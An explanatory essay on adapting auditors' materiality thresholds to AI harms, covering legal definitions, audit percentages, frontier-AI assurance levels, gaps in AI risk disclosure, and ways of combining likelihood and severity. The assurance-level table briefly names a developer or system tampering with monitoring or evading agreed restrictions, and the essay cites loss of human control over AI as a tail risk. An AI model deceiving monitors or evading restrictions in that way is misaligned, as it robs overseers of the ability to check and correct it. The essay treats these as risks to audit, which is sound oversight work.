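# Setting significance thresholds for AI risk when harms are rare but severe

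## What auditors mean by "material", and the two kinds of AI harm at issue

Financial auditors use materiality to decide which errors in a company's accounts matter. They cannot check every invoice, and almost all accounts contain small mistakes, so they set a threshold. They design their work to find errors above it, and they tolerate most errors below it unless those add up to a large one.

People who examine AI systems also have limited time. A chatbot can go wrong in more ways than anyone could investigate, so someone has to choose which behaviours and uses to look into. A significance threshold is the line above which examiners must examine, report or act on an AI behaviour, use or event.

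*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts with access to confidential information verify the safety and security claims of the leading AI developers. It also proposes an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees company auditors in the United States. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and "emergent social phenomena" such as addiction to AI. AI auditing has no established standard for deciding which problems in these areas are too small to matter.

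Financial auditors usually start from a percentage, most often 5% of profit. This works tolerably well for accounts because errors and profits are both sums of money, and most errors are of ordinary size. But a percentage cut-off can miss two kinds of AI harm. The first is an event so unlikely that it doesn't appear in the records of any normal year, but that could kill a million people if it happened. The second is a harm so slight that the people affected never notice it, but that could happen to millions of them every week.

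### The reader's decision as the test

The leading legal definition of materiality comes from an American lawsuit over a takeover. In 1969 National Industries bought 34% of TSC Industries and put five of its nominees on TSC's board, which then proposed to sell all of TSC's assets to National. The two companies sent shareholders a joint proxy statement, the document on which shareholders base their vote. A shareholder, Northway, sued, alleging, among other things, that the statement left out facts about how far National already controlled TSC. The appeals court sided with Northway and held that a fact was material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important.

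The US Supreme Court found that standard too low in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). For an omission to be material, it held, there must be a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder would have thought the missing fact important to the vote. Northway did not have to show that the fact would have changed anyone's vote, only that it would have "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information made available," a phrase that lawyers and auditors still use.

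The same fact can be material in one document and not in another, depending on what else the document discloses. Northway objected that the statement had not told shareholders that National's president chaired TSC's board. But the statement prominently disclosed that National owned 34% of the shares and had supplied half of the ten directors, and the Court would not treat the chairmanship as obviously important given those disclosures. The justices added that if the companies had hidden the 34% stake and the five directors, the omission would have been material beyond argument.

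The justices also argued against setting the threshold as low as possible. Managers who fear being sued over trifles will "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information", which leads shareholders to make worse decisions. An AI audit report that listed every odd chatbot output would have the same problem.

Auditors in many countries follow the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), of which ISA 320 covers materiality in planning an audit. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, issues a UK version with small changes. Under the FRC's *ISA (UK) 320 (Revised June 2016) (Updated September 2025)* (2025), errors and omissions are material if, singly or together, they could reasonably be expected to influence the economic decisions people make on the basis of the accounts. The auditor considers an error's size, its nature, or both, and how it might affect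 readers as a group rather than any particular reader. The auditor assumes that these readers have some knowledge of business and are willing to read the accounts carefully.

"Could reasonably be expected to influence" is a looser phrase than the Court's "substantial likelihood", though the practical gap is probably small. Under an American accounting definition close to the legal one, an error is material if it would probably have changed or influenced the judgment of a reasonable person relying on the report. *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), issued by staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, treats that definition and the Court's as the same in substance. The PCAOB's *AS 2810*, the US standard for evaluating errors found in an audit, also repeats the "total mix" test. The idea these definitions share applies easily to AI. Something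 is material if it is important enough that a reasonable person relying on a report would probably judge differently if they knew of it. Judging differently includes giving the matter some weight without reversing the decision.

### Three lines in one set of accounts

That definition doesn't give auditors the numbers they need to plan an audit. In practice, they need three to decide how many invoices to check.

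For a small company with a yearly profit of 10 million, an auditor who applies 5% to the profit gets 500,000. This is overall materiality, the amount of error above which the auditor treats the accounts as a whole as misleading.

An auditor who searched only for single errors of 500,000 could miss three errors of 200,000 each, which together exceed overall materiality. So the auditor works to a lower limit, called performance materiality, which leaves room for errors that nobody finds or corrects. Here it is 75% of overall materiality, or 375,000. *Materiality in the audit of financial statements*, a 2017 guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), gives an example of how auditors use this figure, and the same reasoning applies to this company. If the company lists 300,000 of prepaid bills, the auditor may leave them unchecked, since even a wholly fictitious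 balance would be below performance materiality. A balance of 450,000 calls for a rough check against what the auditor would expect. At 900,000, the auditor may check a sample of the individual transactions.

The lowest line is the clearly trivial level, which the auditor sets here at 5% of overall materiality, or 25,000. The auditor doesn't need to record errors below it. A clearly trivial error is much smaller than one that is merely "not material". An error of 100,000, for example, is well below 500,000, but the auditor still records it and asks the managers to correct it. Under the FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 450 (Revised June 2016)* (2025), which covers errors found during an audit, a trivial error must be inconsequential both alone and in combination with others, and an auditor who is unsure must treat the error as not trivial. Twenty errors of 25,000 add up to 500,000,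 so the clearly trivial level is safe only while such errors are few or cancel out. ICAEW therefore advises a lower level where past audits found many mistakes.

How standard are these percentages? The FRC's *Audit Quality Thematic Review* (2017) compared the internal guidance of eight audit firms.

| Line | Example company | Firms' guidance in the FRC review |
|---|---|---|
| Overall materiality | 500,000 (5% of profit) | Mostly between 3% and 10% of profit for public-interest entities such as listed companies; 5% the commonest choice in practice |
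| Performance materiality | 375,000 (75% of overall materiality) | 40% to 80% of overall materiality, with one firm allowing 90% |
| Clearly trivial level | 25,000 (5% of overall materiality) | 0% to 5% of overall materiality at all eight firms |

The example company's figures are all ordinary, though 25,000 is at the top of its range. The 75% implies that the auditor sees little risk of error at the company, since ICAEW gives 75% as typical in that case and 50% where the risk is high.

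But these percentages are only conventions. ISA 320 gives 5% of profit only as an example of what might suit a manufacturer, alongside 1% of revenue or spending for a non-profit body. With the same accounts and the same readers, the example company's threshold would be 300,000 at 3% and a million at 10%. The FRC found that the firms' guidance allowed anything from £1 million to £25 million for a company with net assets of £500 million. In ICAEW's worked example, the auditor lowers the threshold from £190,000 to £140,000 in a year when revenue rose, partly because the extra orders were a one-off and underlying profit had fallen. Lowering the threshold also costs money. One company's audit fee rose when its audit committee persuaded the auditor to reduce overall materiality.

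The SEC staff's bulletin opens with an example in which managers and an auditor accept a 4% overstatement of profit because it is under 5%. The staff accept 5% as a first step but more bluntly reject it as the whole test, since a small error can be material because of its nature, for instance when it turns a loss into a profit. The numbers may change again soon, as the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the ISAs, plans to start revising ISA 320 in 2027, according to its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026).

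### Likelihood, severity and exposure

An error in accounts has a size, but the size of a possible AI harm has to be worked out from at least three quantities. Likelihood is the chance that the harmful event happens, on one occasion or over a stated period. Severity is how bad the consequences are if it does. Exposure is the number of occasions on which it could happen, such as conversations or decisions per year.

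An invented example helps to keep these apart. The example assistant is a chatbot whose 100 million weekly users hold 1 billion conversations a week, or 52 billion a year. If something goes wrong in one conversation in a million, it will happen about 52,000 times a year, but most users will never encounter it.

Greater exposure also makes an unlikely harm more likely to happen at least once. If each occasion carries the same small chance *h* of a harmful event, and the occasions are independent, the chance of at least one event in *T* occasions is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies this formula to AI agents, systems that carry out long chains of actions before anyone reviews them. For the example assistant, a failure with a chance of one in 52 billion per conversation has about a 63% chance of happening at least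 once in a year. But *h* is hard to estimate. The same paper points out that harmful actions are rare, so there is little history to estimate it from, and that attackers work to make any past estimate wrong.

Tail harm is harm from events that are very unlikely in any one year but very severe if they happen, such as someone using the example assistant to make a pathogen and start an epidemic. Another example is humans losing control of advanced AI, the main subject of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). The paper argues for keeping likelihood and severity separate because people tend to dismiss improbable events as unrealistic, even when they are severe enough to deserve as much worry as probable ones. Past records give little warning of such events. If the yearly chance of one is one in a thousand, an examiner who looks back over ten years has a 99% chance of finding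 nothing.

The worst AI harms may not be that rare. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgments of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. Under the scenario they considered, the experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between late 2025 and late 2030. Spread evenly, 10% over five years is about 2% a year, which is not a remote chance. These figures are opinions, not observed frequencies, and "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or civilisation-scale harm to things like democratic norms. Small changes in those definitions could move individual risks above or below 10%.

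Cumulative harm is harm that is small in each instance but adds up to a large total across many people or over time. Suppose the example assistant gives a plausible wrong answer in one of every hundred conversations, and the user loses a minute correcting it. Over a year, users would lose 520 million minutes, or nearly 9 million hours.

The auditor's percentages would be badly wrong here if applied unchanged. An examiner who ignored any behaviour found in fewer than 5% of the example assistant's conversations could ignore up to 2.6 billion conversations a year. Even the clearly trivial level, at 5% of that 5%, would let the examiner leave up to 130 million conversations unrecorded.

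### A concept built for accounts

Auditors developed materiality to judge misstatements in accounts, so its fit with AI risk needs to be tested rather than assumed. The definition may apply to AI better than the numbers do. Auditors set overall materiality as a percentage of a financial figure, and it is hard to choose an equivalent base for an epidemic or a billion wasted minutes.

Tail harms also pose a timing problem. Under ISA 320, auditors plan their search mainly by size, because no practicable audit could be sure of catching every error that matters only for its nature. If they do find a small error of this kind, they can judge it then, and managers can usually still correct the accounts, but the first instance of a tail harm to turn up may be the disaster.

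Under the investor's version of the definition, companies with securities registered in the United States must disclose the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, including risks from their AI systems. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 incidents in which AI systems had caused harm with what the companies involved had told investors before and after. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures (errors, breakdowns and attacks), but for 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the news or to democratic processes. In one such case, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, and the filings of its parent company, Alphabet, included no risk of that type before or after.

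The matching was fairly lenient toward the companies, since a general warning about a type of risk counted as a match. Even when Allmendinger and colleagues sorted the risks into seven broad groups instead of 24 types, 42% of the incidents had no match. This does not show that the companies broke the disclosure rule. A reasonable investor may not care how much traffic Turkish news sites lose, and if so, Alphabet's filings were correct under the reasonable-investor test.

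## Deciding what is being judged and for whom

Auditors call a misstatement "material" when a statement is wrong or incomplete enough to mislead someone who relies on it. People who worry about AI often use the word for an event that does enough harm to need attention. Alphabet's filings could therefore be correct even though Turkish news sites lost most of their traffic. A statement can also be badly wrong when nobody has been harmed.

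Suppose the developer of the example assistant publishes a safety report stating that the assistant encourages self-harm in no more than one conversation in a million, and auditors confirm the figure. The claim is accurate, but it still allows for up to 52,000 conversations a year in which the assistant encourages someone to hurt themselves. The report also states that outside experts tested every version before release, but the developer released one minor update untested. Later tests find nothing wrong with the update, and it hurt nobody, but a hospital deciding whether to trust the developer's word would probably want to know that it was released untested.

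The more severe a harm is, the more accurate a claim about it needs to be. If the true rate of self-harm conversations is two in a million, the developer's figure of one in a million is too low by only a ten-thousandth of a percentage point, but it misses 52,000 conversations a year. Most readers would call that a material error, though they wouldn't care about an error of the same size in the rate at which the assistant misspells names.

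But if an auditor only checks claims, a developer that publishes nothing about self-harm leaves nothing to check on that subject, unless a rule required the developer to report on it. Whoever decides what developers must report therefore decides much of what such an auditor can find.

### What a frontier AI audit would promise

The proposal by Brundage and colleagues covers both claims and harms to some extent. Auditors would verify a developer's claims and also evaluate its systems and practices against its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practices. They could therefore criticise a developer that has claimed nothing, but only where there is a written standard to compare it with.

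The standards cover some risks better than others. Brundage and colleagues compared their four areas of risk with the policies of leading AI companies, two American state laws (California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act) and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. All of these fully cover information security. The company policies and the EU code only partly cover the area that includes emotional dependence on chatbots and chatbots' part in self-harm, and the state laws do not cover it at all. An auditor who found the example assistant's 52,000 conversations might therefore have few standards to judge them by.

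The proposal does make some judgments about severity. Its authors checked their four areas against the 300 latest entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. The areas covered every incident except those that didn't involve frontier AI, such as self-driving car incidents, and those without "very significant harms", such as a machine learning book with invented citations. Excluding the book is easy to accept, but the authors give no figure for how much harm would have counted. They also left structural risks out of their design, including the gradual loss of skills as people rely on AI for analysis. They don't oppose auditing such risks, but an audit that followed their plan could miss this cumulative harm.

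How far a reader can trust an audit depends on how deeply the auditors looked, so the proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Length | Rough cost | An example of what auditors could conclude | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | They found no evidence in three weeks that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Any deliberate concealment |
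| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | They reproduced the developer's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Secret training runs; problems in systems they didn't sample |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed threshold | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
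| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | The developer kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. An appendix to their paper discusses which companies auditors should examine.

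These levels measure confidence, which is different from materiality. A financial auditor could be almost certain that a company's accounts contain no error above 500,000, or only moderately confident that they contain none above 50,000. A reader needs to know both the confidence and the size of error it applies to. The description of the levels covers confidence in detail but hardly addresses size. At AAL-3, auditors are supposed to verify all "material aspects" of a developer's safety case, the structured argument that its system is safe, but the description doesn't define "material" or give a number for it. It does mention an "agreed threshold" for training runs, but that concerns computing power, not harm. Two auditors working at AAL-3 for the same developer could therefore disagree about which parts of the safety case they had to check.

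### Investors, or everyone affected

A rule for what matters to a reader must also specify who the reader is. Under financial materiality, the test for investors, a risk counts only if it affects the company's finances. Under impact materiality, effects on people and the environment count even if they never cost the company money. Double materiality requires companies to report on both.

One argument for financial materiality is that harms to other people come back to the company as fines, lawsuits or lost customers, so a company that tells its investors everything they need will end up disclosing the serious harms. Another is that the SEC exists to protect investors, and one might leave it to AI regulation to protect everyone else. Financial materiality also makes an auditor's job easier, because investors mostly want to know about the same thing.

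Those who favour impact materiality reply that some harms never cost the company money, because a person whom an AI system injures may not be a customer and may have no one to sue. Supporters can also argue that publicity changes what companies do. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research in which injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, and another study in which AI providers narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit made those gaps public. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public.

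The EU already applies double materiality to sustainability reports, in which companies describe their effects on the environment and society. *A case study*, a guide by the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants and its counterpart in Australia and New Zealand, explains that a matter is material under the European standards if it passes either the impact test or the financial test. Potential impacts count as well as actual ones. None of the standards' ten topics specifically addresses AI, though the EU was revising the standards when the guide came out.

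IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025) gives an example of how an auditor might serve two kinds of reader at once. A company reports health and safety incidents at a plant. Under local regulations, the authorities would investigate or close the plant only after ten incidents, which is when investors and lenders might lose money. People in the neighbouring community, which supplies most of the workers, say that two incidents would affect whether they took a job there or went on strike. The auditor sets materiality at the lower figure, two incidents.

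This works well for one plant and three groups of readers. It would be harder to apply to a chatbot with 100 million weekly users, because almost anything will matter to some group of them. An auditor who always took the lowest figure would end up with too much trivial information, which the Supreme Court warned about. Like a financial auditor, an AI auditor could consider readers as groups, such as parents or hospital patients, and ignore the sensitivities of any one person, though someone would still have to choose the groups.

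### Whether harms to others reach investors

If harms to other people do also hurt the company, its filings should mention them. Allmendinger and colleagues tested this for AI by collecting 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026 from three public databases, along with 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed AI systems involved in those incidents. They sorted the incidents and the risks in the filings into the same 24 types. For each incident, they checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk in the filings in force when the incident began, and whether it did so at the next opportunity.

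Most of the incidents were excluded because 6,771 involved no company registered with the SEC and another 329 lacked filings from before or after the incident. Of the 1,901 that remained, 845 had a matching risk in the filings both before and after. In 99 cases the risk appeared only afterwards, and in seven only before. In the other 950, or half, the company did not disclose that type of risk either time. Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 cases.

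The filings covered 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society at large, a gap that the overall figure hides. They left out wider harms more often, missing 41% of those that fell on individuals or organisations, 53% of those that fell on groups and 78% of those that fell on society. Companies have disclosed much more since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the share of incidents with no matching risk in the filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Coverage of harms to news, democratic processes and the distribution of power barely improved, with filings missing 99% of them before 2024 and 96% since.

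To test whether the gap could arise by chance because some companies list more risks than others, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within each year. After shuffling, companies would have disclosed the risk beforehand for 54% of system failures and 29% of the harms to society. The real figures were 62% and 1%. The coverage of system failures is therefore only somewhat better than chance, and the more striking result is that companies disclosed the risk beforehand for almost none of the harms to society.

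Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a harm appears in company filings when someone can make the company pay for it. People who suffer discrimination or a breach of privacy can complain or seek compensation. The filings covered fewer than half of those incidents, but far more than the 2% covered when the harm fell on no one in particular. Company size may matter as well. Amazon had already disclosed the relevant risk in only 8 of 150 incidents, and Apple in 12 of 72. A reasonable investor judges a risk against the whole company, so an injury that would be material at a small firm may not be at a very large one. If the aim is to judge the injury itself, a threshold of 5% of profit has the same defect.

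The 2% figure depends heavily on how finely the researchers sorted the risks. When they used seven broad groups instead of 24 types, the share of harms to society that the filings missed fell from 98% to 58%, because a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers then counted as a warning about damage to the news. Counting it that way seems too generous. Even so, the filings missed a larger share of harms to society than of system failures (33%), though the size of the gap is less certain.

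Language models also did most of the reading. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled every incident and every passage that mentioned AI. A human coder checked 100 of each and agreed closely. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.92 for incidents and 0.89 for passages. The samples are small compared with the 9,001 incidents and about 17,000 passages, but agreement that high is reassuring. No human checked whether the matching passages described the harm. Two Claude models each read 94 matched incidents and accepted 89, but models from one developer may well make the same mistakes.

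The data have other limits. The databases rely on press coverage, which favours large, English-speaking companies. The study leaves out private companies, although the databases link OpenAI to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. The researchers could see what companies disclosed but not what the incidents cost them. If the undisclosed incidents cost the companies nothing, financial materiality worked as intended but is the wrong tool for finding harm to the public. If they were costly, companies withheld information investors would have wanted. Allmendinger and colleagues think the first explanation is more likely, given how much more often the filings cover discrimination and privacy.

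One remedy is to add impact materiality, and another is to make the harms expensive. The EU's AI Act, for example, allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for practices it prohibits. A large enough fine would turn a harm to the public into a risk that investors care about. But fines would help only with harms that a regulator has already identified, so an auditor couldn't use them to find new ones.

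### Harms with no common unit

One overall figure for AI harm makes little sense, because a wrong diagnosis, a stolen password and a distorted election have no unit in common, whereas errors in accounts are all sums of money and can be added up. This need not rule out impact materiality, since auditors already check reports whose contents can't be added together. A sustainability report may contain tonnes of carbon dioxide, a count of injuries and a description of how the board oversees climate policy.

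Two IAASB standards are relevant. ISAE 3000 is the general standard for assurance on information other than historical accounts, and would probably govern an audit of an AI developer's safety report today. ISSA 5000 covers sustainability reports and takes effect for reporting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. BDO's *New IAASB guidance clarifies the application of materiality under ISSA 5000*, a summary by an accounting firm, stresses that there is no single threshold for a whole report. Auditors may set different thresholds for different disclosures or groups of similar disclosures.

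For disclosures in numbers, ISSA 5000 has the auditor "determine" materiality, which means arriving at a figure. The standard prescribes no percentage. ACCA's guide uses 1% to 5% for an invented company's emissions, but only as the house method of an invented audit firm. The IAASB's guide shows how far the figure can depend on the subject:

- At a mine, a percentage of the year's deaths may be the wrong measure altogether, since even one death would probably be material.
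- A company has promised to use packaging with at least 50% recycled material and reports 51%. An error of just over one percentage point would turn success into failure.
- In a male-dominated industry, an auditor decides that readers would react to a 3% change in the share of new hires who are women, but only to a 6% change in the share who are men.

For disclosures in words, the auditor "considers" materiality, which means thinking about what could mislead a reader without setting a number. ACCA's guide lists factors from the standard, including how many people a matter affects and how severely. A hazardous waste spill may affect few people but seriously damage the environment. The auditor also asks whether an error could hide a breach of the law, and whether the tone of a description is misleading.

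An AI auditor could borrow most of this without having to measure different harms on a common scale. For the example assistant, the auditor might accept an error of 5% in the reported number of wrong answers about spelling, but treat a single unreported death as material. The auditor would need to use judgment to assess the developer's account of how it decides whether to release a new version, perhaps paying special attention to any step the developer described but didn't carry out.

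The auditor still has to decide whether the report as a whole misleads. IAASB's *ISSA 5000 General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2025) requires auditors to judge uncorrected errors both singly and together, as in an audit of accounts. Errors in the same measure can be added. In an example from the IAASB's guide, errors of 2,550, 1,977 and 1,052 units in the waste reported from three sites total 5,579, which exceeds the auditor's threshold of 5,000. An error in the waste figure cannot be added to an error in the injury count, so if a report had ten measures, each wrong by slightly less than its own threshold, the auditor would have to rely on judgment.

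Separate thresholds also don't rank one harm against another. An examiner can use them to find that a developer's figure for self-harm conversations is wrong and its figure for fraud is right, but with a week left, the examiner still has to choose which to investigate further. Accountants rarely face such a stark choice, because they usually focus on the larger sum of money.

For rare but severe harms, even a perfectly checked report can be useless. A yearly count of deaths from epidemics started with the assistant's help would correctly be zero every year until the first such epidemic. Readers need an estimate of how likely such an epidemic is and a rule for weighing that likelihood against the number of deaths. Human rights due diligence, for example, puts severity before likelihood.

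## Combining likelihood with severity

Putting severity first is one way to combine it with likelihood. An examiner could also multiply the two, place them on a grid, or look only at the worst years. These rules can rank the same harms in opposite orders.

Suppose the example assistant poses two risks. Risk A is a simple cumulative harm of 1,000 units every year. Risk B is a simple tail harm, with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing 1,000,000 units and otherwise causing none. A unit of harm could be a death or a thousand wasted hours, as long as it means the same thing for both risks.

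### Expected loss

The most common rule multiplies each possible amount of harm by its probability and adds up the results. If outcome *i* has a yearly probability *p*ᵢ and a severity *s*ᵢ, the expected loss is Σ *p*ᵢ*s*ᵢ. Risk A (1 × 1,000) and risk B (0.001 × 1,000,000) both have an expected loss of 1,000 units a year. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes severity times likelihood as the usual basis for deciding how much risk to accept in safety-critical industries.

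The main advantage of expected losses is that examiners can add them. Ten risks with expected losses of 100 units each come to 1,000 units, whether or not the risks are independent, so small harms still count toward the total. Examiners can also compare an expected loss with the cost of reducing it. A safeguard that halved the chance of risk B would save 500 units a year on average, as much as one that halved the harm from risk A.

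Many people would still rather live with risk A. Hospitals can plan for 1,000 casualties a year but not for a million at once, and a developer can learn from risk A's early victims, whereas risk B may give no warning. But each of risk B's million victims matters as much as each of risk A's, and over a long enough period the two risks would harm about the same number of people. An examiner who thinks a million deaths at once are worse than a thousand deaths a year for a thousand years can keep the formula and give the disaster a higher severity score. The result then depends heavily on that score, which is a moral judgment.

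The expected loss also depends on the probability. A few years of records would show how large risk A is. If an examiner puts the chance of risk B at 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 100, the expected loss is ten times too low, and ten years without an incident would be likely at either probability. Ziosi and colleagues warn that cost-benefit analysis, which relies on expected values, works poorly for safety decisions when uncertainty is high and for harms that nobody can quantify.

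### Risk matrices

A risk matrix uses categories instead of exact figures. The examiner assigns each risk a category of likelihood, such as "unlikely", and a category of severity, such as "high", and a grid gives a rating for each combination. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets developers report risks this way, or as scores or probability distributions. A matrix is quick to fill in and can include harms that are hard to quantify, such as discrimination.

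In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox proved that risk matrices can give a higher rating to a risk with a smaller expected loss. This can happen even in a two-by-two grid. Suppose likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, and each scale is divided at 0.5. A risk is low if it falls below 0.5 on both scales, high if it falls above 0.5 on both, and medium otherwise. Suppose also that more severe risks are less likely, so that likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75.

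A risk with a severity of 0.4 then has a likelihood of 0.35 and an expected loss of 0.14, but the matrix rates it low. A risk with a severity of 0.7 has a likelihood of 0.05 and an expected loss of only 0.035, but the matrix rates it medium. Every low risk in this example has an expected loss above 0.125 and no medium risk does, so the matrix gets every comparison between a low and a medium risk wrong, whereas random guessing would get about half of them right.

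The blog Eight to Late (2009), explaining Cox's work, calls this kind of negative correlation quite common, because many situations mix likely, mild risks with unlikely, severe ones. Cumulative and tail harms from AI are such a mix. Cox also found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks, partly because very different risks get the same rating. For example, if the top category of severity is "more than 1,000 deaths", the matrix puts 2,000 deaths and a billion deaths in the same category.

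Cox counts a ranking as wrong when it contradicts expected loss, a standard not everyone accepts. Someone who puts severity first would agree that the rare, severe risk in the example deserves its higher rating. But the same grid gives a medium rating to a risk with severity 0.05 and likelihood 0.7, which that person would rank at the bottom.

Better categories would fix part of the problem. If each category covers a factor of ten, the scales have no top category, and the rating is the sum of the two category numbers, the matrix can still rate one risk above another whose expected loss is up to ten times as large, but only if their ratings differ by one. Risks A and B get the same rating, which is correct if expected loss is the standard.

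### Percentile loss and expected shortfall

Banks have long had to deal with rare, severe losses. One of their measures is the percentile loss, which they call value-at-risk. The 99th-percentile loss is the smallest amount *x* such that there is at least a 99% chance the year's loss will be no more than *x*. This measure is easy to explain and doesn't depend on guesses about the most extreme outcomes.

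That independence is a serious defect for risk B. Risk A has a 99th-percentile loss of 1,000, but risk B's is 0 because 99.9% of years pass without harm, and it would still be 0 if the disaster killed everyone on Earth.

Percentile losses are also misleading when risks add up. Suppose the example assistant posed ten independent risks like risk B. The chance of at least one disaster in a year would be just under 1%, so the 99th-percentile loss for all ten together would be 0. An eleventh risk would raise the chance to about 1.1% and the combined 99th-percentile loss to 1,000,000, but an examiner who calculated the percentile for each risk separately would still get 0 for all eleven.

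Expected shortfall is the average loss in a chosen fraction of the worst cases. If VaR(*u*) is the loss at quantile *u*, the expected shortfall over the worst 1% of years is the average of VaR(*u*) for *u* between 0.99 and 1. In a thousand typical years, the worst ten for risk B are one year with a loss of 1,000,000 and nine with no loss, so its expected shortfall is 100,000. Risk A causes a loss of 1,000 every year, so its expected shortfall is 1,000.

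The Basel Committee (2016), which sets international standards for banks, replaced value-at-risk with expected shortfall in its rules for market losses to capture "tail risk". The committee's later *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* kept the change. Expected shortfall is also better suited to combining risks, because the figure for several risks together is never more than the sum of the separate figures. An examiner who adds the separate figures may therefore overstate the total but won't understate it.

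Expected shortfall is a poor guide to cumulative harm, though. Suppose a third risk, C, causes 50,000 units of harm every year.

| Measure | Risk A: 1,000 every year | Risk B: 1 in 1,000 chance of 1,000,000 | Risk C: 50,000 every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| 99th-percentile loss | 1,000 | 0 | 50,000 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% of years | 1,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 |
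| Expected shortfall, worst 10% of years | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Worst possible year | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |

Risk C does fifty times as much harm as risk B on average, but over the worst 1% of years, B looks twice as bad as C. Over the worst 10%, C looks five times as bad as B. No statistical argument determines the right fraction of years to use, so whoever chooses it is deciding how much weight to give disasters compared with everyday harm. An examiner who has to look for both would do better to calculate expected loss and expected shortfall, and investigate any risk that is high on either measure.

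Unlike AI examiners, banks can also estimate their losses from years of daily prices and check the estimates against what happens next. The expected shortfall of 100,000 for risk B comes entirely from the assumed probability of 1 in 1,000, and if that probability is ten times too low, so is the expected shortfall.

### Severity first

Under the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a company that can't address all its harms to human rights at once should start with those that are most severe or that would become impossible to put right if it delayed. Severity here is relative to the other harms the company has identified. According to a United Nations guide to the principles, once the company has addressed the worst harm, it should move to the next most severe, and so on.

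In its strictest form, this rule ranks the more severe risk higher and compares likelihoods only when two risks are equally severe. Risk B therefore ranks above risk A. The rule is practical because people can often agree on how bad an outcome would be even when they have little idea how likely it is. It also prevents a company from using a conveniently low probability as an excuse not to consider a disaster.

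In the UN guide, severity depends on scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it affects) and how far the victims could be restored to their earlier situation. The European sustainability standards (ESRS) use the same three criteria. EU officials have finished revising these standards. According to *Navigating the revised ESRS*, a summary by the accounting firm Forvis Mazars, the new version was due to enter into force on 10 November 2026, and companies must use it for the 2027 financial year.

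Under EFRAG's *2026 Revised ESRS ESRS 1* (2026), a company judges harm that has happened by its severity alone. For harm that might happen, it combines severity with likelihood, and severity takes precedence only if the harm is to human rights. For risks to its own finances, the company combines likelihood with the size of the financial effect. The standard doesn't give a formula for combining these factors.

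A harm's category can therefore change its rank. An epidemic someone started with the example assistant's help would presumably count as a harm to human rights, because it would threaten people's lives. If the assistant helped someone poison a remote lake, the company might count that as environmental damage and give more weight to its low likelihood.

Two other details in the standards would be useful in an AI audit. Companies may not subtract benefits from harms, so the developer couldn't offset deaths with the lives that the assistant's medical advice had saved. When companies estimate a potential harm, they may count a safeguard only if it is already in place and they can reasonably assume it works, so the developer couldn't count a filter it plans to install next year.

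Severity-first rules work poorly for extremely unlikely harms. Taken literally, the strict form would rank a one-in-a-trillion chance of 1,000,001 deaths above a one-in-a-thousand chance of 1,000,000. Since people can always imagine something slightly worse, an examiner could spend all the available time on the most far-fetched scenarios. The UN's wording is less prone to this problem because it refers to the impacts a company has identified, but the ranking then depends heavily on how plausible a harm must be to be listed.

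Cumulative harms pose a different problem. EFRAG's text allows any one of the three characteristics to make a harm severe, so a slight harm to millions of people can qualify by its scope. This prevents companies from dismissing such harms as trivial. But the example assistant has 100 million weekly users, so almost any fault in it has a wide scope, and the rule gives little help in choosing among them.

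### Heavy tails

Risk B involves a single disaster of known size, but real disasters vary in size. For some harms, such as deaths in wars and epidemics, a few of the largest events account for much of the total. Statisticians call such harms heavy-tailed. Human height is not heavy-tailed, since the tallest 1% of adults account for only slightly more than 1% of all adult height.

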